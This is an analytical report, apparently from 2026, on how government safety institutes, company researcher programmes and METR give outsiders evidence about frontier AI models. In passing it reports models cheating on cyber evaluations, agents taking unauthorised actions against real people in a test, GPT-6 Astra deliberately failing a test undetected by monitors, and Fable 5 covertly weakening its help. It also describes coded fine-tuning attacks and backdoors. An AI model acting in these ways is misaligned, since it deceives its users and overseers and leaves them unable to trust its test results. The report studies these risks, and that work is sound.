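These reports are still useful as a check on developers' claims. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading frontier models, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the lag at about eight months across a suite of benchmarks. UK AISI, looking only at cyber tasks, found that V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers forecasting when dangerous abilities will reach open models can compare these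 figures to see how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests.

CAISI published at least two more reports over the summer, one on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and one, jointly with UK AISI, on Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 report also reveals a little about American closed models. The institutes tested those models with their system-level safeguards switched off to make the comparison fair, so the report includes scores that no ordinary user could have obtained.

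Otherwise the public mostly hears about CAISI's work on American models from the developers. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI summarises CAISI's cyber findings in two sentences without a score. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities, and experts who probed it found it marginally more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reports UK AISI's findings on the same model at much greater length, with scores, margins of error and limitations.

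CAISI then seems to have stopped publishing. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out in late July. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November Associated Press story carried by La Nación. In late November, the centre's NIST page still listed the GLM-5.2 report as its latest news.

The centre also had unstable leadership and little money at the time. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. These problems could explain short or late reports. They explain a complete stop less convincingly,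 since CAISI also had a small budget when it was publishing.

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the government recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed the centre's findings as long as it publishes nothing.

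Even the rules for testing are partly secret. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that in early August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. More than a month later, the White House still hadn't released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

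UK AISI's record is much better. Its blog lists tests of at least eight closed models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but doesn't give a total. It has released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so that other researchers can build tests the same way. In July 2026 it reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When its own AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test, it disclosed the incident and later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

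UK AISI doesn't publish all its findings immediately. In February 2026, it estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. AISI published the February figure in May, but by then the figure was out of date because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

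### Independent evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access to it, so most people couldn't test the company's claims about the model's hacking skill. Within about a week, UK AISI published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Each challenge tests a separate skill, whereas a real attack combines many, so UK AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the attack. Mythos Preview was the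 first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulation was easier than many real targets because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that the tests couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process in an attempt, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

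With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, using a standard 95% confidence interval and assuming the attempts were independent. The average number of steps is probably a better guide to how Mythos Preview compares with other models. Readers can judge this only because UK AISI published the number of attempts, the spending limits and the results for other models.

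Other people quickly used the results. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), Willison, a software developer, took the evaluation as independent support for Anthropic's claims. He also passed on an argument by Drew Breunig, who noticed that the model did better the more UK AISI spent on running it. Breunig reasoned that defenders would have to spend more on finding flaws in their systems than attackers spent on exploiting them. His conclusion may be too simple, but he drew it from UK AISI's data, and it went beyond UK AISI's own conclusions.

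Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June because sceptics still thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Some noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. UK AISI had tested GPT-5.5 on the same 32-step attack, and it succeeded once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, that is statistically hard to tell apart from Mythos Preview's three successes, so the sceptics' comparison holds up fairly well on this measure. A developer would struggle to make this comparison fairly because it would need a rival's model with reduced safeguards, whereas UK AISI had suitable versions from both companies.

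This was an unusually good case for outsiders. Within days of the announcement, they got figures as well as a conclusion from a tester that hadn't built the model. Anthropic's staff still had a head start, because they could use an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Nobody without access to Mythos Preview could repeat the tests, so outsiders had to trust UK AISI, which was better than having to trust Anthropic because UK AISI had no product to sell.

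### Who decided that GPT-5.5 was safe to release?

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to the public and relied on safeguards to block the most dangerous requests. Outsiders therefore needed to know both what the model could do and whether the safeguards worked.

UK AISI tested an OpenAI model's safeguards against misuse for hacking and found a serious weakness. OpenAI made several changes in response, but the version it gave the institute for final testing had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model even though, according to its system card, UK AISI was "unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

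OpenAI also arranged separate attacks on the safeguards by outside experts, and it reports that the final configuration blocked every serious attack confirmed in those campaigns. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's statement covers the attacks those experts found, and the card doesn't make clear whether anyone retested the final version against UK AISI's attacks. An internal OpenAI group judged that the safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently, relying on an internal version of the report that the public can't compare with the published one.

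Shakeel Hashim of Transformer concluded from the episode that nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the model was safe to release, and that OpenAI had no duty to listen to the testers even if they objected. He granted that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI could also catch misuse by monitoring accounts, but he criticized leaving the decision to the company. Anthropic or any other developer could have made the decision the same way.

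The complaint is fair, though the episode shows more about the weakness of voluntary testing than about OpenAI's motives. The configuration problem was an ordinary mistake, which OpenAI disclosed, and the company had already improved its safeguards because of UK AISI's work. If UK AISI had been able to insist on another test before release, the mistake might only have delayed the release by a few days. Instead, OpenAI released the model with safeguards that the government's experts had not managed to check.

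An outside researcher learns that UK AISI found a weakness and that OpenAI tried to fix it, but doesn't learn enough to judge the fix. Publishing more would be dangerous while the weakness might still exist. A later report could explain in general terms what kind of safeguard failed and whether the fix worked.

### Which kinds of information do government tests miss?

Government testers learn a great deal about some of the five classes of information and almost nothing about others.

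| Class | What government testers can find out | What usually reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A lot, including about unreleased models with reduced safeguards | UK AISI's results for some models, and summaries in system cards |
| Safety training methods | Whether a model and its safeguards behave well under test, but little about how the developer trained them | General findings |
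| Algorithms | Apparently very little | Almost nothing |
| Company conduct | How a company responds when testers report a problem | Mainly the company's own account |
| Internal use and incidents | How well some internal monitors work, but little about daily use | UK AISI's early findings on monitors |

These gaps exist because testers learn about a model by asking it to do things and recording what happens. They can't tell from its behaviour how many training methods the developer tried first, which of them made the model deceptive, or whether a manager ignored a warning. They also can't tell how much the model speeds up research at the company, which METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate.

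Shlegeris thinks the most valuable private information is about safety training, and government tests provide only indirect evidence about it. UK AISI's alignment work can show that a model still misbehaves after training, which helps a researcher decide which problems to study, but she can't learn from it what the developer has already tried. Government testing covers much more of what matters to someone who studies biological weapons or cyberattacks, provided that the testers publish their findings or she works with them.

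Testing can also come late, because a company may use a model internally for weeks or months before it gives the government a near-final version. The testers then learn about the model before the public does, but after the company's staff. CAISI's announcement that it had tested unreleased models is a good sign, but it doesn't show how long those models had existed.

### Does secrecy buy better access?

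The main argument for confidentiality is that companies share more when testers publish less. A developer may hesitate to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if it expects a critical report on launch day or fears that competitors will learn how the model works. Because the agreements are voluntary, it can refuse. An informed government can get a company to fix a flaw, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5, or help people protect themselves. For example, UK AISI shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on their defences.

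The record gives this argument only limited support. CAISI has published much less than UK AISI about closed American models, and it has secured agreements with five large developers. But CAISI is part of the American companies' own government, which they have reasons to please regardless of what it publishes. UK AISI published detailed results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, and still got to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

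In September, however, the access seemed in doubt. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. UK AISI published its results on Astra three days later, but its blog up to late November lists no evaluation of a newer frontier model. The companies may have withheld them, or UK AISI may not have finished or published its work. If publicity deterred the companies, that would be good evidence for confidentiality, but they may equally have worried about security or about giving their strongest models to a foreign government.

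One argument against confidentiality is that outside researchers gain little from knowledge that stays in a government office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have evidence they can verify, rather than having to accept what AI systems produce on faith in institutions. The same principle applies to government testers. If CAISI finds that a model is safe, a researcher has to trust that CAISI is both competent and free from political pressure, and she has reason to doubt its independence in its present state.

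Government testers are plainly justified in keeping some things secret, such as the details of a working attack or the questions in a test on biological weapons. But UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview shows that a government can publish a test's design, scores and limitations without revealing either. CAISI could do the same for many of its 40 evaluations, if necessary some months after a model's release, when the commercial reasons for secrecy have weakened. Keeping everything secret after that would be harder to defend.

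A safety researcher could get around the secrecy by joining one of the institutes. She could then run experiments on models from several developers before their release, sometimes with the safeguards removed, which a job at the AI Office wouldn't let her do. At UK AISI, she might also publish some of her findings. She still wouldn't see much of how the developers train their models. She would also depend on their goodwill, because if a company stopped submitting models, she would have little more access than its customers.

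## What can independent researchers study through access programmes?

Safety researchers who don't work for a developer or a government institute can still experiment on the companies' models. Anyone in a supported country can pay to use most of them, and OpenAI and Anthropic give some researchers free credits. Researchers can learn more about a model if the company lets them retrain it or look at its internal calculations than if they can only send it prompts.

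### Structured access, from 2022 to 2023

Structured access began as a proposal for limiting the public's use of AI. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that it works best when the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can limit what people do with it and stop them from modifying or reverse engineering it. The aim was to let people use the safe capabilities while keeping the dangerous ones from spreading.

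Outside researchers may need to do exactly what these limits prevent. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early post from the AI governance research centre GovAI, suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial customers have. It also suggested letting researchers study how a model's abilities and behaviour changed during training, and noted that governments could require developers to let outsiders study widely used models.

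In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed giving researchers "minimal sufficient access", meaning as much as their work requires and no more. To apply this principle, a company has to know which questions each kind of access can answer.

| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | A safety question she could then answer |
|---|---|---|
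| Ordinary use through an interface | Send prompts and read the answers | Does the model still refuse a dangerous request when someone rewords it? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to choose each token | How close did the model come to a harmful answer that it rarely gives? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on her own examples | Can a customer train the safeguards away? |
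| Full reasoning traces | Read the whole chain of thought, which companies may hide from customers | Did the model fail a test because it couldn't do it or because it decided to fail? |
| Activations and gradients | Watch and alter the model's internal calculations | Does the model assert something that it internally represents as false? |
| Full weights | Copy the model, change any part of it and keep it | How much of the safety training would survive if someone stole the model? |

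Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and gradients show how small changes to the model would affect its output.

Researchers can often learn more by combining several kinds of access. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model deliberately underperforms on hacking tests. With ordinary access, she can only try other prompts. The model's reasoning traces might show it deciding to fail, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately fail a test without its monitors detecting it. With fine-tuning access, she could train the model on a few solved problems. If its score rose more than so little training could plausibly explain, it probably already had the ability. With access to the model's internal activations, she could tell it to underperform on some tasks, train a simple detector to recognise the resulting activations, and look for the same pattern in the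 original test. None of these methods would be conclusive, but it would be harder for a model to fool all of them.

### Three levels of access for evaluators

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such a list into a standard for outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. They did so because the EU's code is vague about these evaluators' access. Their standard has three levels, each combining access to the model, technical information about it, and time.

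| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts, answers and reasoning traces; versions from different stages of training; versions that don't refuse; safety filters on or off | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Also activations, gradients, training with a custom objective, and direct access to the filters |
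| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about the company's own tests | Also settings for the model's tools, and detailed test methods | Also the detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, and rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
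| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |
| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is the paper's interpretation of the code, and the paper states that others are possible. The levels are also less distinct than their names suggest. The text describes level 1 as leaving evaluators too little time to design their own tests and level 2 as giving them longer, but the minimum time is the same for both.

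In practice, evaluators got only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the time level 1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues also found no frontier developer that had told evaluators more about its training data than level 1 requires. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried level 3's tests of model internals on a closed model. The evidence that such tests uncover hidden behaviour comes from open models. The researchers relied on public information, so some companies may have privately granted more access.

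Proponents of deeper access argue that it makes evaluations more rigorous. An evaluator who can only send prompts covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may miss a dangerous ability. More time and information also help evaluators avoid overstating a danger. But each increase in access adds a security risk. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and someone with access to activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

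Generous access of one kind can't fully make up for shallow access of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Evaluators would find one very hard to detect by sending prompts, even with the full training data. Having many internal documents also doesn't help evaluators much if they have only a few days to read them.

They conclude that companies could provide level 2 access now, and that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the downsides, since companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires. I think this is weak evidence for the second conclusion. It shows that companies value the access they already grant, which is mostly shallow, but they might still reasonably judge that deeper access isn't worth it for them. The stronger argument is that the public bears much of the harm if an evaluator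 misses a dangerous ability, so companies will tend to put too little weight on rigour.

### What do OpenAI and Anthropic offer?

Independent researchers usually get less than level 1 access. Both companies' main researcher programmes provide credits for models that the public can already use.

| | OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program |
|---|---|---|
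| Who qualifies | Researchers at universities and other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority |
| What they receive | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | Normally $1,000 in credits |
| Models | Publicly available ones | The standard public range |
| Decisions | Every three months | Every month |
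| Number of researchers served | No published figure | No published figure |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI refers applicants to its sharing and publication policy | None in the programme's description |

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says the company sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week, and that applicants can buy credits while they wait. The programme therefore saves a well-funded group a little money. It could matter more to a student, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says OpenAI especially wants to support people with limited resources.

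OpenAI invites research on some topics that its access programme doesn't fully support. One is interpretability, including whether researchers can identify the concepts a model uses and extract knowledge it doesn't express. Studying these questions normally requires the model's internal activations, which the programme's credits don't give access to. An applicant could look for indirect evidence in the model's answers or do the main work on an open model.

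Under a newer, much larger scheme, OpenAI planned to give 10,000 academics free use of ChatGPT in the summer of 2026 and to expand this to 100,000 through 2027, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Offers 100,000 Researchers Free ChatGPT Access*. Free use may help a chemist write code or find papers, but it does little for someone who wants to know how ChatGPT itself works.

The companies' fellowships offer more money, as well as contact with staff. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, Anthropic's fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing power and other research costs. Each month's funding is fifteen times the usual credit grant. Anthropic employees mentor the fellows for four months, and the fellows must produce public work, such as a paper. According to Anthropic, the first cohort had only 10 to 15 places.

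OpenAI also pays its safety fellows a stipend and gives them mentors, but says that they "will not have internal system access". The fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, according to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness*. Mentors may still help them avoid problems that the company has already solved, which outside researchers who receive only credits can't expect. Between a quarter and a half of the fellows in Anthropic's earlier cohorts got job offers from the company.

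### Access that ordinary customers can't get

Companies give deeper access mainly to organisations they choose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it offered a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards on biology and hacking, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. It has since set up a biology access programme with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. In November, OpenAI promised four outside assessors access to materials such as source code and saved versions of models in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

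Deeper access can come with tighter control over publication. Anthropic now sorts its outside assessors into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. A customer with ordinary access might therefore be freer to publish an embarrassing result than a lowest-tier assessor who has seen more.

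*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from about June 2026, argues that equal access to models should be a top priority for safety researchers outside the companies. It predicts that the best public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and argues that the same lag will hurt more as progress speeds up. It focuses on letting outsiders use strong models to do their own work faster. One reader pointed out in the comments that studying a model requires other kinds of access, such as fine-tuning and access to internals, and thought these were about equally important.

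The distinction matters for the insider-knowledge argument because a researcher without a strong assistant can still reach the same conclusion, only more slowly. But if she needs a model's activations to test whether it is lying, help from a public model cannot replace them.

### Ordinary access became less useful in 2026

Fine-tuning was once the deepest access an ordinary OpenAI customer could get. In May 2026, OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and in July it closed it to those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Tessl, a software company, notes that business customers can still fine-tune Gemini and Claude through cloud platforms. The models on offer may not be the newest, as Anthropic's page on its researcher programme links to a 2024 announcement about Claude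 3 Haiku.

OpenAI is retiring models that researchers have studied. It shuts down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o in January 2027. Once o3 is shut down, a researcher who doubts a published finding about it can't easily rerun the experiment, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange continued access through its sales team. Anthropic provides certain retired models in special cases, at the normal price.

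Safeguards can also hinder research. Anthropic disclosed in Claude Fable 5's system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

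The secrecy would have been worse for researchers than a refusal, because someone measuring how well Fable could do AI research might have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it. A visible restriction prevents that mistake but still stops researchers from measuring what the model can do.

*Model access for third-parties* suggested that safeguards weren't holding back outside safety work, citing a lack of known complaints. Several readers then described problems in comments. One said that safeguards on hacking had become a huge problem for experiments on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it's untrustworthy. A METR employee said that always working under Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure AI research skills. OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions, but a reader familiar with Apollo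 Research, another evaluator, said that Apollo had no equivalent for Fable. These comments may not be representative, and they date from soon after Fable's release. Anthropic says its safeguards on hacking in Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false alarms.

Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to keep Fable from all foreign nationals, and it complied by suspending the model for every customer. According to the Center for AI Safety, the government reportedly issued the order in response to warnings that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic later restored the model, but a researcher halfway through a study of it would have had to stop.

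### Do the programmes lead to new research?

There is little evidence that the credit programmes produce research that nobody would otherwise have done. A list of papers wouldn't show this, because many of the researchers could have paid for the credits themselves or used another model. Anthropic turns down many applicants, so it could run a better test by comparing what they went on to publish with the work of similar applicants it accepted. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published such a comparison.

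Anthropic says its earlier collaborations showed that supporting talented people in their first safety projects speeds up progress. This is plausible, but Anthropic is judging its own work, and its claim is more about funding and mentoring than credits.

The evidence for fine-tuning access is better, because some findings about closed models plainly depended on it. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a study that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and another model and found that this could weaken their safeguards. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) cites later work showing that fine-tuning can also make a model misaligned. Nobody could have learned this about a closed model just by prompting it. But the researchers used a feature that companies sold to customers, so the credit programmes could at most have made the work cheaper. Doubling OpenAI's credits may therefore not make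 up for the outside research lost when the company closes fine-tuning.

### Can companies punish researchers for testing?

Someone who studies jailbreaks has to try to make a model break its rules, and the company may mistake her work for real misuse. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's programme exempts her from the usage policy. Anthropic says it will take its normal enforcement action if an account triggers too many violations. OpenAI tells researchers to appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake.

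Anthropic offers two ways round this. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to request an exemption, and people who look for jailbreaks can apply to a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws. The exemption favours researchers with contacts at the company, who already hear more than other researchers do. The bounty suits people looking for jailbreaks, but perhaps not researchers who want to run thousands of harmful prompts to learn when a model deceives its users.

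A safe harbour, which is a company's public promise not to sue people or close their accounts for careful testing in good faith, would serve many researchers better. OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their programmes contain no such promise. An appeal helps only after a suspension, when a researcher could already have missed her deadline. A cautious university might not let its staff take the risk.

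The EU code bans retaliation only against evaluators whom a developer has admitted under the code, and SB 53 protects only some employees. Researchers whom no company has admitted have the weakest protection, although they may be the most willing to publish findings that a company dislikes.

### How far can open-weight models replace access?

A researcher with an open-weight model can study its activations, fine-tune it or remove its safeguards without anyone's permission. She can also keep a copy, so the developer can't end her study by retiring the model. She still has to pay for computing power, which can be expensive for the largest models.

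Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which researchers can examine, were about four months behind the best closed ones. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

For many questions, a delay of this length is tolerable. If models get better at hiding their intentions as they become more capable, researchers should be able to study much of this in an open model within months. But the lag is a measure of capability, not training. An open model that matches last summer's Claude on benchmarks didn't go through Claude's safety training, so researchers studying it might never discover how Anthropic's character training fails.

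Open models are also poorly suited to studying the systems that companies build around their own models, such as filters, account monitoring and the monitors that watch internal agents. Outsiders can build their own versions of these systems and learn general lessons from attacking them, but they can't find out whether OpenAI's monitor works without access to it.

### Is wider access safe?

Companies have real security reasons for keeping access narrow. Stanford HAI argues that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risk much closer to that of an open one, because customers can train away its safeguards. A version of a model that never refuses requests could help an attacker if an evaluator misused it or lost control of her account.

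The objection is more serious for some kinds of access than for others. Letting a trusted evaluator read reasoning traces, or giving her four weeks of access instead of one, adds much less risk than giving her the model's weights. A company could also allow many experiments on a model's internals without handing over the model. The researcher would send instructions to the company's servers, which would run the experiment and return only the results. Charnock and colleagues suggest other precautions that are already common elsewhere, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of everything a user does, and work at the company's offices for the most sensitive material. More advanced tools could let an outsider run calculations on data she can't see, but they are still too slow or awkward for routine use on large models.

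Fine-tuning poses a special problem because harmful training data can look innocent. In one kind of attack, a customer teaches the model a secret code and then uses the code to ask for forbidden help. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* tested an AI auditor that examines fine-tuning jobs for signs of an attack. The auditor detected some coded attacks that had evaded other checks, but had more trouble with harmless-looking training that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards slightly. A company could combine such an auditor with customer identity checks, which seems better for safety research than closing fine-tuning to everyone.

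Evaluators can also reduce the risk on their side. At METR, only the people evaluating a model can generate and see its answers, and new staff practise responding to awkward questions about confidential work (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). A large evaluator can adopt such measures more easily than a graduate student can, so strict requirements would tend to concentrate access in a few organisations. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations.

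Developers face a similar risk from their own employees. A reader of *Model access for third-parties* argued that companies will increasingly want systems that stay secure even if someone with an employee's access is hostile, and that they could then extend these systems to outsiders cheaply. The reader thought a company could give one outsider the same access for every five employees who have it without increasing the actual risk much. Security would then be a weaker reason to turn a researcher away, though this wouldn't make the company willing to admit one who might publish something it disliked.

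## Can outside evaluators with access like an employee's close the gap?

A company that won't publish its records can still show them to a few evaluators it trusts. Anthropic did this for METR from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. Nobody could have learned this by testing Claude from outside, because the answers depend on unreleased models and on how Anthropic's staff work.

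### What Anthropic showed METR

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These people held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff on a wide range of topics, but not the most sensitive ones.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data Anthropic shared, which included its unreleased models' scores on internal tests, along with sample tasks. Anthropic also shared records of how much computing power it used for training, how efficient its algorithms had become, how much code its staff produced and how much it spent on running AI agents. METR saw surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them, and forecasts for a future model. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, analysed some of it and met METR's team frequently. METR believes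 these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring how AI speeds up research there.

This access differed from the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for evaluators who test a model, because METR mainly studied Anthropic's records. As Lorica notes, METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems. Its results therefore depend on whether Anthropic recorded and shared the right things, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Still, misleading METR would have been harder than misleading a reader of a system card, because the test scores, spending records and interviews would all have had to agree.

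| What METR wanted to know | Main evidence it saw | Answer it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic improving its models faster than before? | Test scores of released and unreleased models | Probably about twice as fast, on well-specified tasks |
| How much of the speedup comes from AI? | Records of computing power and staffing, surveys, interviews | Perhaps 80%, with a lot of uncertainty |
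| Is anything likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months? | Records on algorithms, computing power and data | METR saw no major obstacle, but isn't confident |

### How METR reached its estimate

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR's central estimate was that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

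The interval covers the uncertainty within one method of calculation, and other reasonable ones gave METR a wider range. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 partly accounts for these doubts.

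The estimate also depends on what the index measures. Most of the tasks have answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have made less progress on vaguer work, such as deciding which research project is worth pursuing. The rate before October 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the speedup. But METR also gives reasons it may have underestimated the speedup. Some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

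To find the cause, METR first looked at training compute, the computing power a developer uses to train its models. More of it usually produces a better model, so a sudden increase was an obvious possible cause. METR had Anthropic's figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, whereas an outsider could only have guessed.

The evidence that AI was the cause is weaker. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered without much thought and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. Suppose a researcher spends six hours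 writing an experiment and six hours waiting for it to run. If AI lets her write it 12 times as fast, the total falls from twelve hours to six and a half, so she is less than twice as fast overall.

People outside Anthropic report much smaller gains. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, described in its *Featured Research*, the median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR was sceptical of even that estimate. Anthropic's staff have better models and may use them more skilfully, but they could also be overestimating their gains.

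METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup is therefore a judgement based on evidence of uneven quality. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Its team also disagreed about the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The figure matters for forecasting because if AI causes most of the speedup, better AI could increase it further, but if most of it came from a single improvement in how Anthropic trains models, the effect might fade.

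### Could outsiders have worked this out?

Outsiders could already have read a similar figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which put the speedup at 1.7 times. METR explained that its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

The unreleased models were more useful for ruling out other explanations, such as a single jump at Mythos. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered four explanations for the faster progress. One was that Anthropic had built a much bigger model, bringing forward gains that it couldn't keep repeating at the same rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it might be about five times as large. Another was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd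 thought this probably wasn't happening but couldn't rule it out.

Todd reasoned sensibly from a public price, while METR had the company's computing records and the scores of three later models. METR's finding covers the whole period since October 2025, and one large model could have caused part of the rise, so the finding doesn't prove Todd wrong about Mythos itself. But later models kept improving at the faster rate, which makes a single jump much less plausible.

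In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI had looked for acceleration using public data. Its researchers fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results they had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attributed to reasoning models. Outsiders could therefore detect that progress had sped up, but they had much less evidence about whether AI-assisted research was now a cause.

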